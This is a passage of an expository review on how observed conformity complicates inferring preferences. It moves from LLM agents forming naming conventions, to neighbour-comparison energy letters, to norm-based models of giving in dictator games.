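The evidence is weaker for Claude than for the others, because a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. Claude was the only model whose groups changed their convention when the share of committed agents was close to the share needed in human groups. Llama 2 groups gave up M only when committed agents made up two thirds of the group. Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on Q drifted to M without any committed agents.

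The bias toward M comes from how agents respond to their records. After one round, a Llama 3.1 agent nearly always repeats its letter if it matched its partner's and switches to its partner's letter if it didn't. Up to this point, it treats Q and M alike. But an agent that played M and met Q, then switched to Q and met M, goes back to M 85% of the time. When the letters in this history are swapped, the agent goes back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third round, agents choose M about 56% of the time overall, so their partners meet M more often, and M's advantage grows.

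### What a value learner would infer from the winners

We can use the softmax rule, with σ set to 1, to calculate the rewards that inverse reinforcement learning would infer from these choices. After two matches on M, a Llama 3.1 agent chooses M 99.9% of the time, so a value learner that observed only such agents would infer a reward for M about 6.9 higher than for Q. After two matches on Q, the agent chooses Q 98.9% of the time, and the inferred reward would be about 4.5 higher for Q. With an empty record, it would be 0.03 higher for M.

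A learner with both sets of data could assume that each agent has a fixed liking for M and also gains a fixed amount from matching. The two figures then put the liking for M at about 1.2 and the gain from matching at about 5.7. This is much better, and more than anyone can learn from American traffic. But it still predicts that an agent with an empty record will choose M 77% of the time, and the true figure is 51%. No fixed liking for M fits all three measurements, because the leaning toward M depends on the agent's recent interactions.

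One can therefore predict the group from individual choices, provided one measures more than the first choice. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how four models respond to every record an agent could have. With two words and a memory of five rounds, there are 1,365 possible records. They then used these responses to simulate groups of any size, with eleven pairs of words.

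Groups strengthened some individual leanings, reversed a few, and developed others that single agents didn't have. For example, single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Single agents from all four models had nearly the same leaning between "her" and "his", yet groups of agents from two of the models favored "her" and groups from the other two favored "his". An observer who saw only the agreed word could not reliably infer which word the members had first preferred.

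Larger groups made the outcome more predictable. GPT-4o agents initially leaned toward neither "White" nor "African", but "African" won 60% of the time in groups of 3, 72% in groups of 10, 98% in groups of 100 and practically always in groups of 1,000.

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains this with a simple model in which one agent speaks, another listens, and nobody earns a reward. If *N* agents share a slight leaning toward one of two labels, that label wins with a probability of roughly 1/(1 + exp(−*mNh*/α)), where *h* is the leaning in log-odds, *m* is the number of labels in each message, and α is how far a listener moves toward each message. Suppose each message contains one label, α is 0.2, and agents would otherwise pick the favored label 50.25% of the time, which makes *h* 0.01. The favored label then wins in about 60% of groups of 8 and 98% of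 groups of 80. In Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o, some groups of 8 settled on "Dog" and others on "Cat", while groups of 800 consistently settled on "Cat".

A large group can average out leanings that differ from one member to the next, but these agents all have the same leaning. Unanimity in a large group may thus reflect a leaning too slight to show up in any one member's choices.

When a group's agents run on different models, the shared name may reflect the preferences of only some of them. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) finds that these groups settle on the name the stronger model favors.

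### Are the models reciting a known result?

Language models' training text probably includes research on coordination games, so Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models may simply be reproducing published findings. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the setup resembled, what to do after a match, and how the game would end. Most models recognized a coordination game and recommended repeating whatever had worked, but fewer predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that, in the code, agents keep only the last name that matched, which makes later matches on that name more likely.

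The original researchers responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). When they asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, every answer was one player, although most of the literature on the naming game is about populations. An agent that knows the game also cannot tell which letter will win, and an agent following a script should have stuck with the established letter when a committed minority arrived. The researchers defend the rule in the code as a standard part of the game, and add that pairs who lock in different names make it harder for the whole group to agree. The 2026 simulations also suggest that the rule is unnecessary, since groups still converge in nearly all cases without it, with agents that just remember their last five rounds.

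The reply is convincing about which letter wins, since a model could not have learned from a textbook that M beats Q, but it is less convincing about convergence itself. Agents that repeat what worked and copy their partner after a failure will usually end up agreeing, and the experiments cannot show whether a model worked out this strategy from the payoffs or learned it from its training text.

In a later independent test, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the game on twelve small models, and groups formed conventions with ten of them. In five models, all of the first twenty pairs matched, always on the first name in the list. All agents had seen the list in the same order, so Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled version. The groups then needed 75 to 129 interactions to converge instead of 50, but still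 settled on the same name as one another. These agents favored one name from the start, as the Llama 3 agents favored A, and needed little negotiation.

Bin Tareaf also rewarded agents for choosing *different* names, and reports that conventions still formed. Bin Tareaf counts this as a sign of robustness, but it supports Barrie and Törnberg, because agents that keep agreeing when agreement loses them points are not agreeing to earn points.

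### What does not carry over to people

Flint Ashery and colleagues say that they do not use the models as stand-ins for people, and the evidence supports their caution. Bin Tareaf could estimate a tipping point for seven models, and none fell between the human figures of 21 and 25%. The comparison is rough because the estimates were all 20, 30 or 40%. Presentation can also make a large difference. Groups of one small model, Phi-3, formed a convention in 90% of runs when a sentence described the agent's character, and in none when a table gave the same description.

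De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is. More randomness slowed agreement among Llama 3.1 agents but sped it up among agents running a larger version of Phi-3. The speed at which a group agrees is therefore a poor guide to how strongly its members prefer to agree.

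The groups in most of these experiments also consist of identical copies, so any quirk in one agent is shared by all of them. People's quirks differ and may partly cancel out, so a large human group is less likely to turn a tiny leaning into a unanimous choice. A researcher also cannot give people an empty record, because anyone asked to name a face has known many people with names, and their first choice already reflects them.

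Centola and colleagues also warn that people's emotional and psychological commitments can make an established behavior harder to change than a name in a paid game. When they added a bias toward the established name to their mathematical model, the minority needed to overturn that name was only slightly larger. That result comes from simulated players, though, and the people in their experiment had used the name for only a few dozen rounds.

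## Household energy use: doing what others do

Unlike players in the naming game, who earned money by matching their partners, households earn nothing by matching their neighbors' electricity use. Most don't know how much their neighbors use, but some change their own use when researchers tell them. Utilities now send such comparisons to millions of homes, often as part of randomized trials, so the evidence is unusually good.

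### Two meanings of "descriptive norm"

The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues use "descriptive norm" for a perception of what people commonly do in a given situation. In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), Schultz, Nolan, Cialdini and colleagues pair it with the "injunctive norm", a perception of what people commonly approve or disapprove of. Bicchieri reserves "descriptive norm" for what people prefer to do only if they expect others to do it.

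Carrying an umbrella in a rainy city is a descriptive norm for Cialdini, since everyone knows that others do it. For Bicchieri it is only a custom, like wearing a coat in a Pittsburgh winter. Bicchieri and Dimant (2019), in *Nudging with Care*, point out that this difference affects what a campaign can achieve. Telling people how many others carry umbrellas will change nothing, but the same kind of message may work where people's preferences depend on what others do. A survey of what people think others do is enough to identify a descriptive norm in Cialdini's sense, but not in Bicchieri's.

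Bicchieri has given two answers to whether a descriptive norm can exist while nobody follows it. According to *The Rules We Live By*, it can, because people in a town where everyone walks on the right of the sidewalk may still be disposed to walk on the left if the others did. But Bicchieri and Dimant hold that a descriptive norm ceases to exist once people abandon it, and cite Sweden's switch to driving on the right. The earlier answer fits the conditional definition better. It also means that a group can be ready to adopt a practice that no one has observed there.

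### Why anyone would copy the neighbors

One reason people copy others is that other people's behavior is evidence of what is possible. If a family learns that its neighbors heat a similar house with a third less gas, it knows that using less is feasible and probably bearable. The other reason is that people want to fit in or dislike being the wasteful household on the street. The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard drew a similar distinction in 1955, and the same person can have both motives.

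We can tell the two motives apart by asking whether a heating engineer's advice could replace the neighbors' example. It could if the family only wanted evidence, but it would not change a wish to match the neighbors.

A value learner should treat the two families differently. The first has a private preference for a warm house and a low bill, and the neighbors only changed its beliefs about how to get them. An assistant with a better method could recommend it to this family even if nobody else on the street used it. The second family would dislike standing out, even if the method worked better.

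Copying others because their choices seem to be good evidence can also make a group look better informed than it is. If each household sets its thermostat by watching those that chose earlier, everyone may end up relying on the first one or two, which economists call an informational cascade. A hundred identical thermostat settings might then reflect only a couple of independent judgments about what is comfortable.

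### Messages on the door

Schultz and colleagues ran their experiment on 290 households in San Marcos, California, whose electricity meters were visible from outside.

1. Researchers read each meter twice, two weeks apart, to get a baseline.
2. They hung a message on each door with the household's own daily use, the neighborhood average, and some tips, such as using fans instead of air conditioning.
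3. For a random half of the households, they also drew a happy face if use was below average and a sad face if it was above.
4. They left a second message a week later and took a final reading three weeks after that.

The table gives daily use in kilowatt-hours before the first message and in the week after it.

| Household | Message | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
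| Above average | Average and sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average | Average and happy face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

The increase in electricity use among low users became the best-known result. They had apparently learned that they could use more and still be normal, and a drawing of a smile seemed to prevent the increase. Bicchieri and Dimant write that everyone appeared to move toward how much electricity they now expected others to use.

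Regression to the mean could also explain these changes. Every household got a message, so the changes could be measured only against each household's own baseline. A family that was away for part of the baseline fortnight would count as a low user and then use more once it came home, while a family with houseguests would count as a high user and then use less once they left. Both groups would move toward the average even if nobody read the messages.

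*The power of regression to the mean* (2015) tested this explanation in two experiments with students, one on eating fruit and one on unhealthy snacks. Half of the students received feedback about the norm and half received none. The feedback had no effect. The experiments studied eating rather than electricity use, but regression to the mean can create the same illusion in any quantity that fluctuates from week to week.

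The evidence for the effect of the happy face is stronger, because random assignment should have spread vacations and houseguests evenly between the two message groups. Low users who got the face increased their use by 0.65 kilowatt-hours less than those who did not. Based on the published means and test statistics, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. In the final three weeks the gap was 0.88 kilowatt-hours, which chance would produce about 4% of the time, but by then the researchers had excluded 41 households whose use had crossed the average between messages. The face probably had some effect, but a single study of this size is weak evidence for a general rule about approval.

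### Letters to 600,000 homes

The company Opower turned the idea into a product, the Home Energy Report. Allcott and Kessler (2016), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, describe the version they studied. One side of the letter compares the household's energy use with the average for about 100 nearby homes of similar size and with the cutoff for the most efficient fifth of them. A household gets one smiley face for using less than the average and two for using less than the cutoff. The other side has tips, such as opening the shades on sunny winter days or sealing drafty windows.

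*Social norms and energy conservation* (Allcott, 2011) evaluated these letters with randomized trials covering 600,000 households, including control groups that received no letters. The average program cut electricity use by 2.0%, about as much as a short-run price increase of 11 to 20% would. The tenth of households that had used the most electricity cut their use by 6.3%, and the tenth that had used the least cut theirs by 0.3%.

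Regression to the mean cannot explain these results, since it would affect the control groups equally. Unlike in San Marcos, the low users did not increase their use. The smiley faces might have prevented an increase, so Allcott compared households just above and just below a cutoff, which used nearly the same amount of electricity but received different ratings. The ratings played an insignificant role in keeping relatively low users from increasing their use. This comparison is more informative about households near a cutoff than about the very lowest users.

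If people simply wanted to match their neighbors, low users should have started using more energy. They did not, so the letters seem to have worked more as useful information, or as a reproach to heavy users, than as a pull toward the average. Low users may also have had little left to cut and no wish to use more. The 2% reduction is therefore good evidence that the letters work, but much weaker evidence that people follow a descriptive norm in Bicchieri's sense.

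Asking people about their motives may not reveal which one applies. Nolan, Schultz and colleagues (2008), in *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, surveyed 810 Californians about saving energy. Respondents' beliefs about what other people did predicted their own conservation better than their other beliefs, yet they rated other people's behavior as their least important reason to conserve. Part of the correlation could arise because people who save energy assume that others do too. The researchers' field experiment avoids that problem. In it, a message about other people's behavior changed energy use more than messages giving other reasons to conserve.

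To be effective, a comparison must also involve people whose behavior matters to the recipient. Bicchieri and colleagues found that in India, family and close friends influenced decisions about sanitation but neighbors did not. A letter comparing a household's sanitation with its neighbors' would have had little effect there, even if people's preferences depended strongly on what others did.

### What stays behind when people move

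When a resident moves out, Opower stops sending letters there, but the utility continues to read the meter. Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026), in *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?*, used this to study nearly 140,000 movers in 38 experiments. Before they moved, the letters had cut their energy use by 2.1% in the long term. After the move, 52% of that reduction remained at the home they had left.

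The new residents did not receive the letters. Brandon and colleagues therefore attribute the part of the reduction that persisted after a move to equipment the previous residents had installed, such as efficient light bulbs and weather stripping, and the rest to their habits. This assumes that the letters did not affect who moved out or in, and that people left the equipment behind. These assumptions are plausible for such a mild intervention, and the available data broadly support them. Habits accounted for most of the effect in rental homes, whose residents have less reason to invest in the building.

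A value learner with only meter data could therefore attribute low energy use to the current resident's thrift when the cause is a door seal that a previous resident installed. That resident may have installed it because of what the neighbors did, but it will keep saving energy regardless of what anyone now believes about the neighbors.

### Smaller effects in better studies

Early research suggested much larger savings. Delmas, Fischlein and Asensio, in *Information Strategies and Energy Conservation Behavior*, pooled 156 field trials from 1975 to 2012 and found an average reduction of 7.4%. The effect was smaller in the more rigorous studies. Many of the trials also tested other kinds of information, so better methods don't explain all of the gap between 7.4% and Allcott's 2.0%.

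Later reviews report more modest results. Caffaro, Biresselioglu and colleagues (2022) find that interventions based on social norms or incentives mostly achieve small reductions. Khanna, Danilenko and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral, information and monetary interventions to reduce energy consumption*, report a small to moderate average effect, but this average covers payments and general information as well as comparisons with neighbors. Since striking results are easier to publish than null ones, the true average could be lower.

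The effect also varies with how much energy people already use. J-PAL's *Reducing energy and water use through information and social comparisons*, a review by a research center that runs randomized trials, cites five evaluations in which heavier users cut back more. The letters had a smaller effect in Germany than in the United States, perhaps because German households use less energy. A single estimate of how strongly people respond to their neighbors would therefore be misleading even if the studies had no flaws.

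### What households would pay for the comparison

A household that uses less energy after a letter may be better or worse off. Allcott and Kessler use a simple model to show why. In the model, people use gas until one more unit is worth only *p* + *μ* to them. Here *p* is the price and *μ* is a "moral price", the guilt of using another unit or the pride lost by not saving it. Raising *μ* by ten cents has the same effect on gas use as raising *p* by ten cents.

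Suppose gas costs $1 a unit and a letter leads a household to use 98 units instead of 100. Suppose also that a price increase to $1.10 would have had the same effect. The meter reading is compatible with at least three explanations.

| What the letter did | Change in the household's welfare |
|---|---|
| Corrected a mistake about how much gas was worth using | +$0.10 |
| Added ten cents of guilt for every unit used | −$9.90 |
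| Added ten cents of pride for every unit saved below 100 | +$0.10 |

In the second case, the household feels $9.80 worth of guilt over the 98 units it still uses, and the comfort it gave up was worth 10 cents more than the money it saved. A value learner that treated every reduction as a satisfied preference would count this $9.90 loss as a gain.

Allcott and Kessler tested whether people wanted the letters. They sent up to four letters over one winter to about 10,000 households in New York State, then offered them a series of choices between a check alone and a check plus four more letters. Someone who chose four letters and a $9 check over a $10 check valued the letters at $1 or more. Someone who chose a $9 check over four letters and a $10 check would pay at least $1 to avoid them. A lottery selected one of each respondent's choices to carry out, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

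J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States* reports that households would pay about $2.80 on average for a second year of letters. One in five would pay at least $9, but 34% preferred not to receive the letters even for free. People valued the letters at $0.69 less if they were randomly given a version of the survey reminding them that the letters compared them with their neighbors. Heavy energy users were more likely to say that the letters made them feel pressured or guilty.

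Only 16 households had canceled the letters on their own by the following September, although canceling took one phone call. Many who disliked the letters may have disliked them only mildly. Still, an observer who treated not canceling as approval would have concluded that more than 99% of households were happy to be compared.

The researchers estimated that the second year of letters raised social welfare by $0.77 per household, after subtracting about $2.10 per household in money, time, comfort and psychological costs. The usual method ignores those costs and would have overstated the gain almost fourfold. In the published version, *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Allcott and Kessler (2019) calculate that sending the letters only to the households predicted to benefit most would double the gain.

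### Neighbors who resemble one another

The experiments show how people respond to new information about their neighbors. A value learner will usually have only records of what neighbors did, and neighbors tend to behave alike. They may be imitating one another. They may also have similar tastes, because people with similar incomes and habits choose the same streets, or live in similar circumstances, such as the same weather and houses of the same age.

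In a 1993 paper, the economist Charles Manski called the difficulty of separating these explanations the *reflection problem*. Someone who knew nothing about mirrors and saw a person and their reflection move together could not tell which was causing the other to move. Similarly, a group's average behavior may influence its members, but it is also just the average of what those members do.

Careful statistics may not help, as a small example shows. Suppose a household's daily electricity use rises by 1 kilowatt-hour for every extra $10,000 of its own income, and by another 1 for every extra $10,000 of average neighborhood income.

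Perhaps nobody imitates anybody. Houses in richer neighborhoods are bigger and draftier, whoever lives in them, and this adds the second kilowatt-hour.

Or perhaps the houses make no difference, but when their neighbors use more, people raise their own use by half as much. If everyone's income rises by $10,000, use rises by 1 directly and by half of the total increase through imitation. The total increase is then 2, since 2 is 1 plus half of 2. A household whose own income stayed the same would use 1 more, half of its neighbors' increase.

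Both explanations predict the same records, however many households they cover. A change that reaches only some households would help tell them apart. A utility could insulate a random half of the houses on each street and see whether energy use also fell in the other half. Any such fall would be hard to explain by shared weather or tastes.

The letters don't show why neighbors used similar amounts of energy before anyone sent them. Most households had little idea how much energy their neighbors used, so they could hardly have been matching them. People may already have had conditional preferences but lacked the empirical expectations they needed to act on them. Weather, buildings and prices are therefore the more likely explanation for the original similarity.

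### Three explanations of the same 90%

A model by the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf (2001) makes the ambiguity easy to calculate for choices with two options, such as whether to turn the heating down at night. Turning it down counts as +1, leaving it on counts as −1, and *m* is the average choice. If 90% of households turn it down, *m* is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Each household has a private leaning *h*, which is positive if it favors turning the heating down, and feels a pull *J* toward what it expects others to do. Turning it down is worth *h* + *Jm* and leaving it on is worth the negative of that. Under the softmax rule with σ set to 1, the log-odds of turning it down are 2(*h* + *Jm*), and the average choice of households with those odds is tanh(*h* + *Jm*), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. Expectations are correct when the average that people expect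 is also the average they produce:

*m* = tanh(*h* + *Jm*)

With *m* at 0.8, this implies that *h* + 0.8*J* is about 1.10. This equation has two unknowns, so many combinations of *h* and *J* fit. For three of them, the table shows the share of households that would turn the heating down if they held different beliefs about other households.

| *h* | *J* | If they believe 90% do | If they believe 50% do | If they believe 10% do |
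|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0 | 1.37 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| −0.1 | 1.50 | 90% | 45% | 7% |

When people believe the others are evenly split, *m* is 0, so the middle column shows what they would do without the pull of others. In the first row nothing changes, because everyone was following a private leaning. In the last row only about 45% would turn the heating down, so the practice followed by 90% goes slightly against what most households privately favor. A value learner that ignored the neighbors would always choose the first row.

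The three cases also differ in how easily a change in expectations could undermine the practice. In the last row, if households came to believe that fewer than about 60% of the others turned the heating down, even fewer would do so, which would lower expectations further until only about 5% turned it down. In the second row, the share would settle at 10% if expectations fell below one half. In the first row, a false rumor about what others do would not change how many households turn the heating down.

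### Which data would separate them

The most direct method is to give randomly chosen households different information about what the others do and see how many turn their heating down. If the share stays at 90%, *J* is 0. As with driving, we learn little from a small change in what people expect. Households that believed 80% of the others turned the heating down would do so 90%, 84% or 83% of the time in the three cases, and the last two figures are nearly impossible to tell apart.

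Even if people believe that the others are evenly split, the difference is only between 50% and 45%, which would take about 800 households to detect reliably. Researchers also can't honestly tell people that half of their neighbors do something when 90% do, so they would have to find comparison groups in which the true figure is lower. Experiments on rule-following, such as the red-light case discussed below, can measure this dependence for each person.

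Another approach is to compare groups that are alike but have no contact with one another. If there is no pull, all of them should be near 90%. In the second case some would settle near 90% and others near 10%, and in the third the low groups would be near 5%. The comparison works only if the groups are alike, which the reflection problem makes hard to establish from records alone. Assigning people to groups at random, as in the naming game, would be safer, but nobody can do that with whole neighborhoods.

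Brock and Durlauf found that records of many different groups can sometimes be enough to tell the influence of others apart from private leanings. In the income example, imitation and bigger houses had identical effects because every relationship was a straight line. The tanh curve flattens near its ends, so the influence of others produces a different pattern across groups than private leanings do. This works only if the curve has the assumed shape and no unmeasured difference between groups produces the same pattern.

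A good estimate of *J* still would not show why people respond to one another. It could reflect a mix of treating neighbors' choices as evidence, wanting to match them, and perhaps sensing that the neighbors expect it. The effect of such expectations is easier to isolate in experiments where people divide money. Offering a random half of the households a visit from the heating engineer would separate the use of neighbors as evidence from the other two motives. If *J* shrank among the households that accepted, they had been using their neighbors for information, and an assistant could advise them without considering what the rest of the street does.

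## Sharing money with a stranger: doing what others expect

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one person, called the dictator, some money, say $10, and lets them decide how much to pass to a stranger, who has no say. The two usually never meet, so the dictator gains nothing by giving. Yet more than 60% of dictators typically give something, and the average gift is about 20% of the money, according to *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007).

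The dictator may make these gifts because she thinks people in her position are supposed to. She knows that someone in authority has just handed her free money and asked about sharing it. Many economists have read the gifts as a measure of generosity, but a generous dictator would presumably give in other settings too, while one who gives because others expect it may stop once she thinks they don't.

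### The conditions for a social norm

*The Rules We Live By* sets out when a rule counts as a social norm in a population. The rule must apply to a situation where people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. A large enough part of the population must also meet two conditions.

1. They know that the rule exists and that it applies to this kind of situation.
2. They prefer to follow it if they hold both of the following expectations.
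   - *Empirical:* enough other people follow the rule.
   - *Normative:* enough other people expect them to follow it. For some people this is sufficient. Others must also believe that those people want them to comply and may reward or punish them.

People differ in how many others are "enough" for them. One dictator may share if she thinks half of the others do, and another only if she thinks nearly all do.

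Like a descriptive norm, a social norm can exist while nobody follows it. If 80 people out of 100 would share if they held both expectations, but all of them have become cynical about the others, an observer would see every dictator keep the money.

When both expectations are in place, people may comply because they fear punishment, want to please, or accept that what others expect of them is reasonable. The first two reasons matter much less when nobody will ever know who gave what. If a norm explains gifts in an anonymous dictator game, it is probably mainly because dictators accept the expectation as reasonable. A dictator who gives for that reason has no unconditional wish to give money to strangers, but she isn't simply yielding to pressure either.

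### How a norm changes a game

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the chapter's example, each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $4 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who care only about their own money will both defect and get $1 each instead of $2.

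In Bicchieri's model, each player has a sensitivity to the norm, *k*, which is 0 for someone who doesn't care about it. When someone breaks the norm, a player's utility is their money payoff minus *k* times the largest loss that the breach causes to anyone other than the person who broke it. A sensitive player therefore dislikes being the victim of a breach as well as committing one.

Suppose the norm is to cooperate and both players have a *k* of 2. A player who defects against a cooperator gets $4 but costs the other player $2, so her utility is 4 − 2 × 2 = 0. The cheated player's utility is 0 − 2 × 2 = −4. The table shows one player's utility before and after accounting for the norm.

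| What the two players do | Money only | With the norm, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| She defects, the other cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| She cooperates, the other defects | 0 | −4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game. A player now does better by cooperating if they expect the other to cooperate, though defecting is still better if they expect defection. With these payoffs, the change happens whenever both players' *k* is above 1.

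Cooperation then depends on how likely the other player is to cooperate. If that probability is *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*) on average and defecting is worth 1 − *p*. Cooperating is better if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. (The chapter gives the threshold as one half, which is too low for these payoffs. At one half, cooperating is worth −1 and defecting is worth 0.5.) A committed norm-follower who thinks a stranger is only 60% likely to cooperate will therefore defect, and her choice will look the same as a selfish player's.

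It is also possible to mistake kindness for norm-following, because a kind person may cooperate without following any norm. To tell the two apart, the chapter proposes that the experimenter tell a player that the other player will have to do the opposite of whatever she does, so she must either cheat or be cheated. A kind player would rather be cheated, provided it doesn't cost her too much. A player who cooperates only because of the norm has no reason to make that sacrifice.

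### One dictator, two readings

In a $10 dictator game with a norm of equal division, a dictator who keeps *x* dollars, where *x* is at least 5, leaves the stranger with 10 − *x*. That is *x* − 5 less than the norm prescribes. Her utility is therefore

*x* − *k*(*x* − 5).

The norm matters to her only if she has the relevant expectations. Otherwise, her utility is just *x*. The table shows both cases for a dictator whose *k* is 2.

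| Dollars kept | Utility if the expectations hold | Utility if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

She keeps $5 in the first case and $10 in the second, although her sensitivity to the norm is the same in both. She would seem perfectly fair to someone who saw only the first choice and perfectly selfish to someone who saw only the second.

The leading rival explanation is that people have stable *social preferences*, meaning that they care about other people's payoffs as well as their own. In the best-known version, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of *inequity aversion*, people dislike having more than others, and dislike having less. Suppose a dictator loses β for every dollar by which she is ahead. If she keeps *x*, she is ahead by *x* − (10 − *x*), or 2(*x* − 5), so her utility is

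*x* − 2β(*x* − 5).

This is the norm formula with *k* equal to 2β. As long as expectations stay the same, we can't distinguish the two explanations, however many $10 dictator games we observe. Their predictions differ when expectations change, because β doesn't depend on what the dictator believes about others. A value learner that assumed inequity aversion would conclude from our dictator's first choice that β is at least one half, and from her second that it is at most one half.

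Neither formula fits the many dictators who give something, but less than half. Both are straight lines in *x*, so the best choice is to keep either $5 or $10, except in an exact tie. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, describe a model by Benjamin and colleagues that allows intermediate gifts because people choose a weighted average of what they privately prefer and what their social group prescribes. A dictator who would privately keep $10, in a group that prescribes keeping $5, keeps $8 if she gives the prescription a weight of 0.4. But a dictator who ignores the group and privately prefers to keep $8 also gives $2, so we can't tell the two apart from a single gift.

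### When others' behavior and others' opinions conflict

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, tested which expectation matters more by giving dictators information about earlier participants. One group learned that most of these people had been generous, and another that most had been selfish. A third group learned that most thought one should be generous, and a fourth that most thought one should be selfish. Other groups learned both what most people had done and what most thought one should do.

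Each kind of message changed dictators' expectations and their gifts when nothing contradicted it. When the two messages conflicted, only the message about behavior made a difference. Dictators' beliefs about what others approved of did not significantly predict their gifts once the researchers accounted for dictators' beliefs about what others did.

Bicchieri's conditions imply this result for people who learn that others approve of sharing but don't share. They lack the empirical expectation, so the norm gives them no reason to share. But the experiment is weaker evidence that normative expectations are necessary. If what others do were enough by itself, sharing would be a descriptive norm in Bicchieri's sense. Better evidence comes from people who received no contradictory information. In an experiment by Schram and Charness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, dictators'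 choices changed after they heard what a group of uninvolved people thought they should do.

*Descriptive Norms and Guilt Aversion* (Danilov, Khalmetski and Sliwka, 2021) mathematically analyzes a further problem with experiments that reveal only one fact about other people. A dictator may want to do what other dictators do, or she may want to avoid feeling guilty about giving the stranger less than the stranger expects, a motive economists call *guilt aversion*. Information about what dictators do is also evidence about what strangers expect, and vice versa. In a town where people usually tip 15%, for example, a waiter will probably expect about 15%, so a visitor who learns what the waiter expects can guess what other customers do.

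For example, suppose the average gift is either $2 or $5, and a dictator considers both equally likely. The stranger has a private hint that is right 80% of the time. If the hint points to $5, the stranger expects 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = $4.40. If it points to $2, the stranger expects $2.60. The dictator learns that the stranger expects $4.40. She feels no guilt about disappointing people and only wants to give what others give. But she can work out that the hint pointed to $5, so her best guess about the average gift also becomes $4.40, and she gives the same amount as she would if she wanted to meet the stranger's expectation.

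The same thing happens in reverse if a dictator who cares only about the stranger's expectation learns the average gift. Earlier evidence for either motive could therefore have been evidence for the other.

Danilov and colleagues solved this problem by showing dictators both the recipient's expectation and the average gift of earlier dictators. A dictator who knows the average learns little more about it from the recipient's expectation. Both facts affected gifts, but the average had the stronger effect. Dictators gave less to recipients who expected little, but mostly ignored high expectations, and even gave less when expectations were extremely high.

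In a second experiment, dictators saw their own recipient's expectation and that of a recipient paired with someone else. Both expectations were equally good evidence of what dictators usually give, so someone who only wanted to give what others give should have responded equally to both. The unrelated recipient's expectation had little effect on giving, which suggests that some dictators care about disappointing their own recipient.

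The expectations in these experiments were predictions of how much dictators would give. A recipient can expect $1 but think she ought to get $5. Although the experiments separate guilt from imitation, they therefore do not measure the effect of normative expectations.

### Adding an option to take

If dictators give because they care about the recipient's payoff, adding an option they don't want to use should not change what they give. List tested this with students at the University of Maryland. Everyone received $5, and each dictator received another $5 to divide. Some dictators could only give, and others could also take money from the recipient. In a final version, dictators and recipients first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

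| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Giving dictators the option to take a dollar halved the share who gave anything. The first group was small, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and List notes that an earlier experiment by Bardsley had a similar result. Under the usual models of inequity aversion, the option to take should not have stopped anyone from giving, since every gift possible before was still possible.

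The dictators were not purely selfish either. In the fourth group, where the money was earned, 66% neither gave nor took, although they could have taken $5 from a stranger without consequences. This suggests that many people will leave a stranger's money alone if the stranger has worked for it. A value learner would infer a taste for giving if it saw only the first group, and a taste for taking if it saw only the third.

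List argues that the available options change what dictators think others expect of them. Giving nothing looks selfish if it is the meanest thing a dictator can do, but fairly decent if she could have taken money from the recipient. This explanation is plausible, but List did not measure anyone's expectations, and one can explain almost any result by assuming a suitable norm after seeing it.

### Measuring the norm separately

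*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) addressed this problem by measuring the norm before explaining the behavior. Krupka and Weber described a dictator game to people who were not playing it and asked them to rate every possible choice on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Raters earned money for matching the ratings of others. Someone who saw nothing wrong with keeping all the money, but thought that most people would condemn it, therefore had a reason to rate it inappropriate. The method measures what people jointly recognize as appropriate rather than their personal normative beliefs.

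Krupka and Weber then assumed that a separate group of dictators cared about money and about these ratings, which they converted to a scale from −1 to +1. A choice that leaves a dictator with *x* dollars and has a rating of *N* is worth

*V*(*x*) + γ*N*,

where *V*(*x*) is the value of the money to her and γ is how much she cares about acting appropriately.

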